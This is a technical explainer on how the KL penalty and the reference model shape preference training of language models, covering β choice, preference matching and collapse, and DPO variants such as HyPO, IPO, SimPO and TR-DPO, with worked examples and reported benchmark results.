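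Exact ties are an exception. When a program marks each output right or wrong, every policy that is always right gets the same expected reward. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model conditioned on being right. In his example, the reference gives five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are right. The limit gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions as before. Among policies that are always right, this one has the smallest divergence from the reference. Similarly, when ridge regression has more features than examples, its solution approaches the shortest of the many coefficient vectors that fit the data perfectly as the penalty vanishes.

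This also means a weaker penalty cannot undo every effect of the reference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that if two responses have equal rewards, the policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference at every β.

A real network may not be able to represent the limiting distribution. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates for the five-output problem. One is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right proportions among correct answers. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. We can calculate from his numbers that the first candidate scores higher on the objective when β is above about 0.064, and the second when β is below that. A low enough β can therefore make a lopsided policy the better choice, even though the ideal policy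 is not lopsided.

### The highest true reward as the target

The simplest target for judging undershoot is the highest true reward. Suppose the reward model is exactly right and the rewards differ between responses. It follows from the algebra that any policy trained with a positive β has a lower expected reward than the best response, so every such policy undershoots by this standard.

The shortfall may still be tiny. If the reference gives the better of two responses 20% probability and the reward gap is 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives it 99.98%. The shortfall is large only when the reference gives the better response very little probability, or when the reward gap is small compared with β.

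This target suits questions with a correct answer better than matters of taste. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine two responses that split human labellers 51% to 49%. A model that maximises the reward gives the first response every time, so almost half the labellers never see the answer they prefer. Errors in the reward cause a separate problem, covered in a later section.

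### The best reward for a given divergence

If divergence is undesirable, a second target is the most reward a policy can get at a chosen level of divergence. The optimal policy π* always meets this target at its own level of divergence, because any policy with the same divergence and more reward would score higher on the penalised objective.

Suppose the reference gives A and B 50% each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The expected reward is then the same as the probability of A:

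| β | Expected reward | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 0.69 |

None of these policies is wrong by this standard. They diverge from the reference model by different amounts, depending on β. At the optimum, a small increase in divergence raises reward by β times that increase. Saying that a fully trained policy stopped short therefore means that someone set β too high.

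Researchers often work with this target implicitly. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares two training algorithms by running each with many penalty coefficients and plotting the reward-model score against the divergence. The two curves nearly coincide. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a value chosen in advance, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

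A policy can fall below the curve when training is incomplete or inefficient, and it can diverge less than its developers intended. The penalty causes neither problem if β is set for the intended divergence. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) goes further and treats π* as the learning target, so by definition the penalty can't cause a shortfall. The reason to choose one level of divergence over another has to come from the benefits of staying close to the reference model, such as fluent text and a reward model that remains accurate, because neither approach provides one.

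### Matching the spread of preferences

Xiao and colleagues propose a target that requires no choice of divergence. A policy is preference matching if the probability of each response is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

With two responses this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so if 73% of preferences favor one answer, the model gives that answer 73% of the time. Xiao and colleagues ask for this only where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion or taste.

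The matching policy is also what π* becomes when β = 1 and the reference gives every response the same probability. Real references are not uniform, so a KL-penalised policy generally misses the target even when the reward is exact. It can miss in either direction. Suppose again that A's reward is 1 higher than B's, so the target is 73%. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives A:

| Reference gives A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β that gives 73% |
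|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 99.98% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | over 99.99% | 1 |
| 60% | 80% | 92% | over 99.99% | 1.68 |
| 80% | 92% | 97% | over 99.99% | none |

At β = 1, the policy that starts from 20% undershoots, reaching 40%, while the policy that starts from 80% overshoots, reaching 92%. For the first policy, multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by 2.718 gives odds of 0.68, which is a probability of 40%.

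When the reference gives A a probability of 80%, no positive β brings the policy to the target. The reference already favours A more than people do, but because people still prefer A, training raises its probability further. Reaching the target would require lowering that probability below 80%.

Xiao and colleagues write that early stopping can reduce the bias but not remove it. That is true for the policy moving from 80% to 92%, where stopping sooner does less damage. But stopping the other policy partway between 20% and 40% leaves it further from the target than letting it finish.

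Preference matching produced poor results when applied literally to text. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy (variety in the output), which in theory gives exactly the matching policy. They measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is and is low for ordinary prose. With OPT-1.3B, a small open model, it rose from about 7 to 2,344. The formula gives some probability to every possible token sequence, and there are an astronomical number of these, most of them nonsense.

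Sensible text can cause a similar problem. If A has a reward of 1 and 100 paraphrases of B each have a reward of 0, the matching policy gives A a probability of only 2.6%, although people prefer A to any one of the paraphrases 73% of the time. The target depends on which responses count as separate options, and language has no natural list of such options.

Their remedy was to drop the reference term only for responses to which the reference gives at least a threshold probability, and to keep the ordinary KL penalty for everything else. They measured the mismatch by sampling two responses to each test prompt and computing the divergence between the policy's relative preference for them and the reward model's. These are the results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1:

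| Training method | Divergence from the reference | Preference mismatch | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.01 | 2.23 | 4.82 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.62 | 5.08 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 0.07 | 1.57 | 5.64 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.71 | 10.73 |

The model with the ordinary penalty hardly moved from the reference and had the worst match. Models that moved further matched better up to a point, beyond which both the match and the text got worse. This looks like undershoot by the matching standard, but the training objective changed along with the distance, so the models do not lie on one line from the reference. The reward model also supplied the preferences that the policies had to match, and β = 1 is a much stronger penalty than most developers use.

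### Preference collapse

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, the optimal policy greatly sharpens preferences. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference model favors neither response, the policy at β = 0.1 gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. The policy almost never expresses the minority's view, a problem called preference collapse.

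The term covers two problems. Xiao and colleagues define it as the policy inheriting the imbalance of a reference model that gives one response almost all the probability. For pairs of responses sampled from Llama-2-7B, they found that the reference's relative preference was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect that length is the cause, because the probability of a response falls roughly exponentially with the number of tokens. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, uses the term for the concentration of probability that comes from optimising the reward strongly. A weaker penalty may help with the first problem, but it makes the second worse.

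Researchers also disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues argue that it does. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy under the penalty can still produce any response the reference model can, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee is weak in practice, since the minority response in the 80% example is still possible but appears only one time in a million.

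All three follow from the same formula. The KL penalty combines a reward for entropy with a penalty on text that is unlikely under the reference, and β sets the weight of both. A small β weakens the pull toward the reference but also removes most of the pressure toward variety. Slocum and colleagues propose giving the two parts separate weights. With a weight of 1 on entropy and 0.1 on the reference term, the policy in the two-response example gives A a probability of 70% when the reference gives it 20%, and 76% when the reference gives it 80%. No single β could bring both results this close to the target of 73%.

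Slocum and colleagues' method worked best at a setting between the ordinary penalty and proportional representation, and they do not recommend exact matching. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and much of that may be random error. Where disagreement is random error, favouring the majority removes noise, as taking a vote would. Similarly, according to an appendix to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, β may usefully recalibrate an imperfect reward, but any value other than 1 adds bias when the reward is perfect.

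### Whether the shortfall is systematic

A ridge estimate is systematically short in the sense that, with enough examples, its average always lies between zero and the true coefficient, even when noise makes it unwise to shrink less.

The KL penalty reliably makes a policy stop short only if the target is the highest reward. If the target is the best reward for a given divergence, a fully trained policy reaches it, provided that β was set to match that divergence. If the target is the spread of human preferences, the policy may undershoot or overshoot, depending on the prompt. At β = 1, it undershoots when the reference gives the preferred response less than half of the pair's probability, and overshoots when the reference gives it more. At β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, it undershoots only if the reference gives the preferred response less than about 0.01%. Such imbalances occur between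 long responses, so a single model can undershoot on some prompts and overshoot on others.

An average over prompts can hide this. Suppose the reference gives A 20% on one prompt and 80% on another, and the target is 73% for both. Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 moves the policy from 40% to 65% on the first prompt and from 92% to 97% on the second. The total squared error falls from 0.14 to 0.06, even though the policy was already past the target on the second prompt and is now further from it.

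## How the reference model weakens DPO's training signal

The previous section described where a fully trained policy should end up. The reference model also affects the size of the steps DPO takes to get there. On pairs that the reference ranks wrongly, these steps can become very small before the policy has corrected the order.

### The weight on a pair

The DPO loss on one pair is −log σ(β(m_π − m_ref)), where m_π and m_ref are the margins of the policy and the reference. Its gradient is

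$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\;\sigma\big(-\beta\,(m_\pi - m_{\text{ref}})\big)\;\nabla m_\pi.$$

The last factor is the direction that raises the policy's margin fastest. σ(−β(m_π − m_ref)) is the pair's weight, which lies between 0 and 1. Training starts at the reference model, so the two margins are equal at first and every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether or not the reference ranks it correctly. After that, the weight depends only on how far the policy's margin has moved. It is 0.27 once the margin has risen by 1/β, 0.12 after 2/β and 0.05 after 3/β.

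Yuan and colleagues give an example where this causes trouble. With β = 1 and a reference margin of −3, the reference gives the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the preferred one. Training has raised the policy's margin to −1, which still leaves the rejected response 2.7 times as likely. The weight is σ(−2), or 0.12. A loss that ignored the reference would have a weight of σ(1), or 0.73, about six times as large. They call this drop in weight "premature satisfaction".

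The weight never reaches zero, so with enough training the policy would still correct the order. To see how long that takes, suppose training could move the margin of a single pair directly, in infinitely small steps. Solving the resulting equation at β = 1 gives the time until the policy's margin reaches zero:

| Reference margin | Time with DPO | Time without the reference |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
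| −3 | 22 | 4.0 |
| −6 | 408 | 7.0 |

Under DPO, the time needed to correct a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly grows exponentially with the size of the reference's error, but only about linearly when the reference is removed from the loss. Early stopping therefore hurts these pairs most, much as stopping a regression early leaves the directions in which the data vary least furthest from their least-squares values.

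The effect depends on β times the reference margin. At β = 0.01, a reference margin of −3 is harmless, because the weight is still 0.49 when the policy's margin reaches zero. Reproducing the middle row of the table would require a reference margin of −300 (with all times longer by the same factor). Margins that large can occur between long responses, especially when their lengths differ.

### HyPO and the pairs it changes

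Yuan and colleagues call a pair pessimistic when the reference margin is negative. They measured the margins of three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 response pairs. The best-aligned version had the fewest pessimistic pairs, but they still made up about 45% of the dataset, so using a better reference solves only part of the problem.

Their fix, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), changes one term of the loss, replacing m_ref with max(0, m_ref). Pairs with a pessimistic reference are then treated as if the reference were neutral, and all other pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss. In the example above, the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.73.

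In the cleanest test of this change, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and with HyPO from the same supervised checkpoint, for one pass over the same data, at β = 0.01. The HyPO model ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for the DPO model. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for DPO, and its raw win rate was 28.5%, compared with 21.9%. DPO with an added supervised loss on the preferred responses, which is another way to raise their probability, reached a length-controlled win rate of only 26.1%.

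The headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that does more than clip the reference margin. It also uses a reference model that has already been through preference training and adds a fixed margin that the policy must exceed. On Llama-3-8B, that version gained 10.4 points to reach 34.7%, and clipping alone accounted for 4.5 of those points.

Some of the gain may also come from length. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer responses have lower probabilities, so HyPO probably gives extra weight to many pairs in which people chose the longer answer. The raw win rate rose more than the length-controlled rate, which fits this explanation, though both improved.

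### When the wrong order is the optimum

A defender of DPO can reply that the weight fades for a good reason. In the example, the policy's margin is 2 above the reference's, so DPO's modelled probability that people choose the preferred response is σ(2), or 88%. If 88% of people do choose it, 88% of labels push the margin up with a weight of 0.12, the other 12% push it down with a weight of 0.88, and the two cancel. The policy has then reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, even though it gives the rejected response 73% of the pair's probability.

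This follows from the formula for π*, which multiplies the reference's odds by exp(reward gap/β). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) writes the multiplier as a/(1 − a) raised to the power 1/β, where a is the fraction of raters who choose the preferred response. With a = 88% and a reference margin of −3, π* ranks the two responses correctly only if β is below about 0.67.

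HyPO therefore changes the optimum as well as speeding up training. Clipping the reference margin to zero moves the optimal margin in the example from −1 to 2, so the policy gives the preferred response 88% of the pair's probability. At β = 1, this is exactly the preference-matching target. The change is a mistake if the reference margin on such pairs is informative, and an improvement otherwise. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the error when a pair is mislabeled and the reference model ranks it correctly.

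Theorists disagree about whether this behaviour is correct or a failure. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) score a policy by how often its probability ratio of preferred to rejected response exceeds the reference's. DPO's loss is well suited to this measure, which would count the policy in the example as correct. They caution that a good score does not establish that the answers are better, since both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that for large β the loss approaches β × max(0, m_ref − m_π), which is zero once the policy's margin reaches the reference's. When the reference margin is negative, the target is also negative, so a policy can have a low loss while preferring the rejected response, which the paper classes as a failure.

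The reply explains only a small part of what happens in practice. Chen and colleagues used their formula to calculate how many pairs a perfectly trained model would rank correctly, over a range of β, and compared the results with released models:

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Perfect training: lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91% | 99% |
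| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67% | 93% |

The ideal figures are on the high side because the calculation treats raters' unanimous preferences as nearly certain, which is enough to reverse most rankings. The actual figures are low partly because of response length, and averaging the log-probability over tokens raises them to 53% or 54%. With the same adjustment, the lowest ideal figure is still 73%. These models rank far fewer pairs correctly than the optimum of their own objective would, so the position of that optimum cannot be the main reason for their low accuracy.

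### How rarely DPO reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues also tracked the rankings while training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used three random seeds for each model and checked the rankings on a sample of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they report in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from larger margins on pairs already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to climb.

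Their explanation matches the fading weight. A policy ranks a pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(−β m_ref). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. If β m_ref is −3, the loss must fall below 0.05 to reverse the order, but if β m_ref is −0.03, it only needs to fall below 0.68. The average loss can therefore fall a long way without correcting the pairs that the reference model ranks badly.

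Correcting more rankings does not necessarily produce better answers. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with the win rate of Pythia's own responses, judged by GPT-4. Both rose while the model was close to the reference, but further away the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. They found the same reversal in a second experiment when they multiplied the reference's margin in the loss by factors between 0 and 2. Some of these policies had therefore already moved too far from the reference to get the best win rate, even though DPO stops very short when judged by ranking accuracy.

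### Finding the best β

A weaker penalty is the obvious remedy for a signal that fades too early. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested it on two open models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B. They trained each on UltraFeedback for up to three passes and picked the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The win rates here are length-controlled AlpacaEval scores, and "ranked" is the percentage of validation pairs that the policy put in the right order:

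| β | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: ranked | Tulu: win rate | Tulu: ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5 | 9.4 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3 | 10.0 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4 | 10.5 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5 | 7.9 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4 | degenerate | 68.0 |

The developers of the Zephyr and Tulu 2 models had used β = 0.1, but a penalty five to ten times weaker did better on this benchmark. The gains were only 2.2 and 1.1 points, and sampling error on about 800 prompts can reach 1.3 points for a single score, but both models' scores rose and then fell steeply as β decreased. Halving β from its best value put Tulu below where it started, and halving it again made its output collapse. Ranking accuracy kept rising throughout, even when the output collapsed.

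Liu and colleagues examined individual tokens to find the cause of the collapse. As β fell, the policy's probabilities for a few tokens moved far from the reference's, some by a factor of about 22,000 on average. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most probability, so answers grew longer. A penalty on whole responses does little to prevent such extreme changes in individual tokens. A policy can therefore move too far from the reference on a few tokens while still ranking 40% of pairs wrongly.

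The best β also depends on the reference. Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model with a stronger model as the reference. With Mistral's official instruction-tuned model as the reference, Mistral-7B scored 20.3%, and the best β was 1, a hundred times higher than before. This fits the regression results, where a strong pull toward a good estimate does little harm. The trained model still scored slightly below the new reference, which scored 20.6%.

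A stronger reference model did not always help. Llama-3-70B itself scored 34.4%, but Mistral-7B scored only 15.4% when trained with it as the reference, less than with Mistral's own checkpoint. Using Llama-3-70B as the reference did help Tulu slightly, bringing it to 11.2%, while the Mistral reference left Tulu below its starting score at every β. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reference needs to be related to the model being trained, for instance by sharing a base model or similar pretraining data.

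### Unanimous preferences and runaway margins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the penalty in DPO can also be too weak to matter. If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives y′ a probability of zero, however large β is. In Chen and colleagues' formula, this is the case a = 1, which makes the multiplier infinite.

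This can happen even when people disagree, because most preference datasets record only one judgement per pair. If 80% of people prefer one response and only one of them is asked, the recorded preference will be unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible responses, comparing each pair once. The comparisons gave a consistent ranking, and DPO converged to always giving the top response at every β they tried. They argue that conventional RLHF is less prone to this because, in practice, the reward model underfits such data and its rewards stay finite.

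The training signal from a unanimous pair fades but never vanishes or reverses, so the margin keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training time. For such pairs, β sets how quickly the policy moves away from the reference, but how far it moves depends mainly on when training stops. The same run can therefore stop too soon for pairs the reference ranks badly and too late for pairs it already ranked well. This argument is weaker for a large network than for three responses with separate parameters, because a network learns from many similar pairs at once, and where their labels conflict, the combined preference is no longer unanimous.

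Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives each pair a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(m_\pi - m_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

IPO trains the policy's margin to exceed the reference's by 1/(2β) and pulls it back if it goes further. With two responses, unanimous preferences and a reference that gives both responses equal probability, IPO raises the preferred response's probability to 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO pushes it toward 100% at both values. But IPO does not fix a pair that the reference ranks badly. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the target margin at β = 1 is −2.5, so IPO would push the policy's margin back from −1 toward the reference's.

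*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO becomes ordinary least squares when the policy is log-linear, because the margin is then a linear function of the parameters. If we measure the parameters from the reference, the solution is 1/(2β) times a vector that does not depend on β, so halving β doubles every parameter. Extrapolating the converged model to λ = 2 would therefore give exactly the model that half the penalty would have produced. Ridge regression and early stopping, by contrast, do not shrink every direction by the same factor.

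### Losses without a reference

If the reference causes the fading, one could leave it out. Liu and colleagues tried the simplest version, using the policy's own margin in the DPO loss without subtracting the reference model's margin. They showed that this corresponds to replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. At its best setting, the reference-free version ranked 69.7% of validation pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for DPO, but its win rate was lower (12.8% compared with 16.3%) and its responses were twice as long.

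Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, made the idea work with two changes. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, so that length no longer counts against it, and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed amount γ. If A_w and A_l are the averages for the preferred and rejected responses and c is a constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(c\,(A_w - A_l) - \gamma\big)\big].$$

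The weight on a pair now stays above 0.5 until the preferred response leads by γ/c per token, whatever the reference thought of it. Meng and colleagues compared the method with DPO and IPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval, tuning each one. The "base" models had only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the "instruct" models were the developers' released versions:

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
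|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1 | 11.8 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 26.8 | 20.3 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.3 | 35.6 | 44.7 |

IPO, which is meant to stop margins from growing without limit, did worse than DPO in all four settings. SimPO did best in all four, and it also did well with real users. A version of Google's Gemma-2-9B trained with SimPO ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, compared with 36th for the model it started from.

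Removing the reference accounts for only part of SimPO's advantage over DPO. On the base Mistral model, SimPO without the required lead γ scored 16.8%, 1.7 points above DPO. Without averaging over tokens, it scored 11.9%, below DPO, and produced long, repetitive text. On the instruct model, SimPO without γ scored 30.9%, keeping most of its advantage. The DPO baseline also varies a lot between experiments. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base Mistral model, DPO scored 22.6% and SimPO 27.3%. SimPO still led, but DPO's score had risen by 7.5 points, more than the difference between the methods.

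SimPO saves about 20% of the training time and 10% of the memory because it doesn't run a reference model, but it also doesn't explicitly limit how far the policy can move. Meng and colleagues found that the divergence from the starting model still stayed fairly small, which they credit to low learning rates, varied data and the robustness of large models. They saw no collapse when they tuned the method properly, but warn that without a reference a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. As they increased γ, the ranking of held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate rose and then fell.

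### Underfitting and overfitting in the same run

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, describe DPO as allocating gradient poorly in two ways. It can make large updates on correctly ranked pairs, which they call overfitting, and small updates on wrongly ranked pairs, which they call underfitting. For an example of overfitting, take β = 1 again, with a reference margin of +3. The pair is already ranked correctly by a wide margin when training starts, yet DPO gives it a weight of 0.5, while a loss without the reference would give it 0.05. SimPO avoids the underfitting, but its fixed γ can still cause large updates on correctly ranked pairs. HyPO does not address the overfitting, since it changes the loss only for pairs that the reference ranks wrongly.

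Deng and colleagues start from SimPO and replace its margin γ with one that adapts to each pair, large when the policy ranks the two answers wrongly and zero when it ranks them correctly. They report higher ranking accuracy and better results on instruction following and reasoning. Their definitions assume that a pair needs little more training once it is in the right order. This assumption fits the goal of making the better answer likelier, but it fits the KL-penalised objective less well, because a policy that favours the better answer 51 to 49 may still be far from that objective's optimum.

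Some failures that look like a weak signal are unrelated to the strength of the pull toward the reference model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable parameter, too few to represent every distribution over them. The policy starts with equal probabilities and an average reward of 1. With one set of comparison counts, DPO lowers the probability of the best response from 33% to 21%, and the average reward falls to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO moves the parameter in the opposite direction and the average reward rises to 1.17. With the first set of counts, moving the parameter twice as far from its starting value would reduce the average reward further, to 0.85.

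## Training with a moving, weaker or absent reference

If the reference model holds a policy back, developers can reduce its influence during training. Some update the reference as the policy changes, and others relax the penalty on particular tokens. Many recent recipes for mathematics, code and tool use omit the KL penalty.

### Repeating the penalised step

Suppose training reaches the optimal policy for some β, and a second round then uses that policy as its reference. The first round multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales, and the second round does the same again. After k rounds with the same reward,

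$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This is the optimum for a penalty of β/k toward the original reference. In the earlier example, the reference gives the better response a probability of 1%, and that response's reward is 1 higher. At β = 1, one round raises the probability to 2.7%, two rounds to 6.9% and ten rounds to 99.6%. Single rounds at β = 1, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively, give the same probabilities.

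Moving the reference therefore produces no policy that a weaker penalty could not, as long as each round reaches its optimum and the reward stays fixed. If developers re-estimate the reward between rounds, the exponent contains the sum of the k rewards, so the result is the optimum at β/k for their average. Averaging partly cancels errors that vary from round to round but leaves errors common to every round unchanged.

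*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), a reinforcement-learning paper, proves that repeated steps of this kind never lower the expected reward. The current policy has zero KL penalty, so a new policy replaces it only if the extra reward is at least as large as the penalty. The guarantee applies to the reward used in training, which may be a flawed proxy.

The rounds have no natural end, so some developers add a second penalty toward the initial model. *REBEL* does this for summarisation with a learned reward. It subtracts γ times the current policy's log-ratio to the initial model from that reward, with γ = 0.05. If every round reached its optimum, the log-ratios would settle at the values given by a single fixed penalty of γ. With β = 1, each round would move them 5% of the remaining distance to those values.

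### Moving the reference in DPO

In each round of iterative DPO, developers sample new responses from the latest policy, label which ones are better, and run DPO with that policy as the new reference. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the Self-Rewarding framework, in which the policy also scores its own responses. The reward then changes between rounds along with the reference, so an improvement could come from either.

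In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) update the reference model during training without collecting new data. Their method, TR-DPO, has a soft and a hard version. After every training step, the soft version replaces the reference's weights with a weighted average of the policy's weights and the reference's old weights. The hard version copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ steps.

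Both versions bring the reference's margin on each pair closer to the policy's, which restores the training signal that fades in ordinary DPO. Right after a hard update, every pair has a weight of 0.5 again. In the earlier calculation for a single pair at β = 1, DPO took 22 units of time to correct a reference margin of −3 and 408 for −6. Resetting the reference to the policy each time the margin rises by 1 cuts those times to 8 and 16. But the updates also strengthen the training signal on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, and they keep raising IPO's finite target margin.

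The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3-8B. The soft version uses a weight of 0.8 on the policy, and the hard version uses τ = 32. KTO is a related training objective that weights losses more heavily than gains.

| Method | Base: fixed | Base: soft | Base: hard | Instruct: fixed | Instruct: soft | Instruct: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
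| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The reported gains on the base model are probably overstated. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from the SimPO paper instead of training those models themselves. Yuan and colleagues' DPO run on a supervised Llama-3-8B checkpoint scored 24.3%. Against that score, TR-DPO would lead by about 3 points instead of 9.

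Gorbatovski and colleagues did train both methods on Pythia models of three sizes, and TR-DPO won eight of twelve comparisons. On summarisation with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the hard version won 49.4% to 41.0%, but the soft version lost 40.0% to 47.8%. *TUR-DPO* (2026) tests a slowly moving reference in a variant of DPO and reports a gain of only 0.4 points on each of two tasks.

If TR-DPO only weakened the pull toward the reference, lowering β would work equally well. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried several values of β with the 2.8-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts. When both methods had moved equally far from the original checkpoint, and that distance was large, TR-DPO's answers got better ratings than DPO's. Its best rating was also higher. They suggest that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which shifts probability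 to text unlike anything in the data. They think the fading training signal then makes this shift hard to reverse. In a small artificial problem, DPO did shift probability to such sequences, and TR-DPO reduced the shift. If this explanation is right, a moving reference changes the direction in which training moves the policy as well as how far, so TR-DPO's gains do not show that the DPO policy had merely stopped too soon.

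### Moving the reference in reinforcement learning

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use a soft update in reinforcement learning. At each update, the reference keeps a fraction η of its old weights and takes the rest from the policy. Their analysis gives the policy's lead over the reference when conditions change slowly. Along one direction in the weights, let g be the slope of the reward, s the curvature of the KL divergence and ε the learning rate. The lead settles at

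$$\frac{\varepsilon g}{1-\eta+\varepsilon\beta s}.$$

With a fixed reference (η = 1), the policy stops when its lead reaches g/(βs), the solution for small changes derived earlier. With η below 1, the policy keeps its lead while both models go on moving, so the penalty slows the policy without limiting how far it moves. Both models move at (1 − η)/(1 − η + εβs) of their speed without a penalty, which is half if η = 0.99 and εβs = 0.01.

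Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. The moving reference raised the average score on seven datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%. Computing the KL divergence more precisely raised it further, to 42.3%, which accounts for most of the total gain. On six mathematics benchmarks, the moving reference raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 50.3% to 52.8%.

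Hard updates to the reference during long runs are called reference resets. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA in eight successive runs, with β = 0.0001. When validation scores fell or levelled off, they copied the policy into the reference and restarted the optimiser. The second run kept the first run's settings, and its scores continued to improve. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on programming problems dropped sharply. Restarting the optimiser may explain part of the difference. The complete recipe improved mathematics scores by 14.7% and coding scores by 13.9%. These gains cannot all be attributed to the resets, because the recipe also added data, changed the reward and varied the number of samples per prompt.

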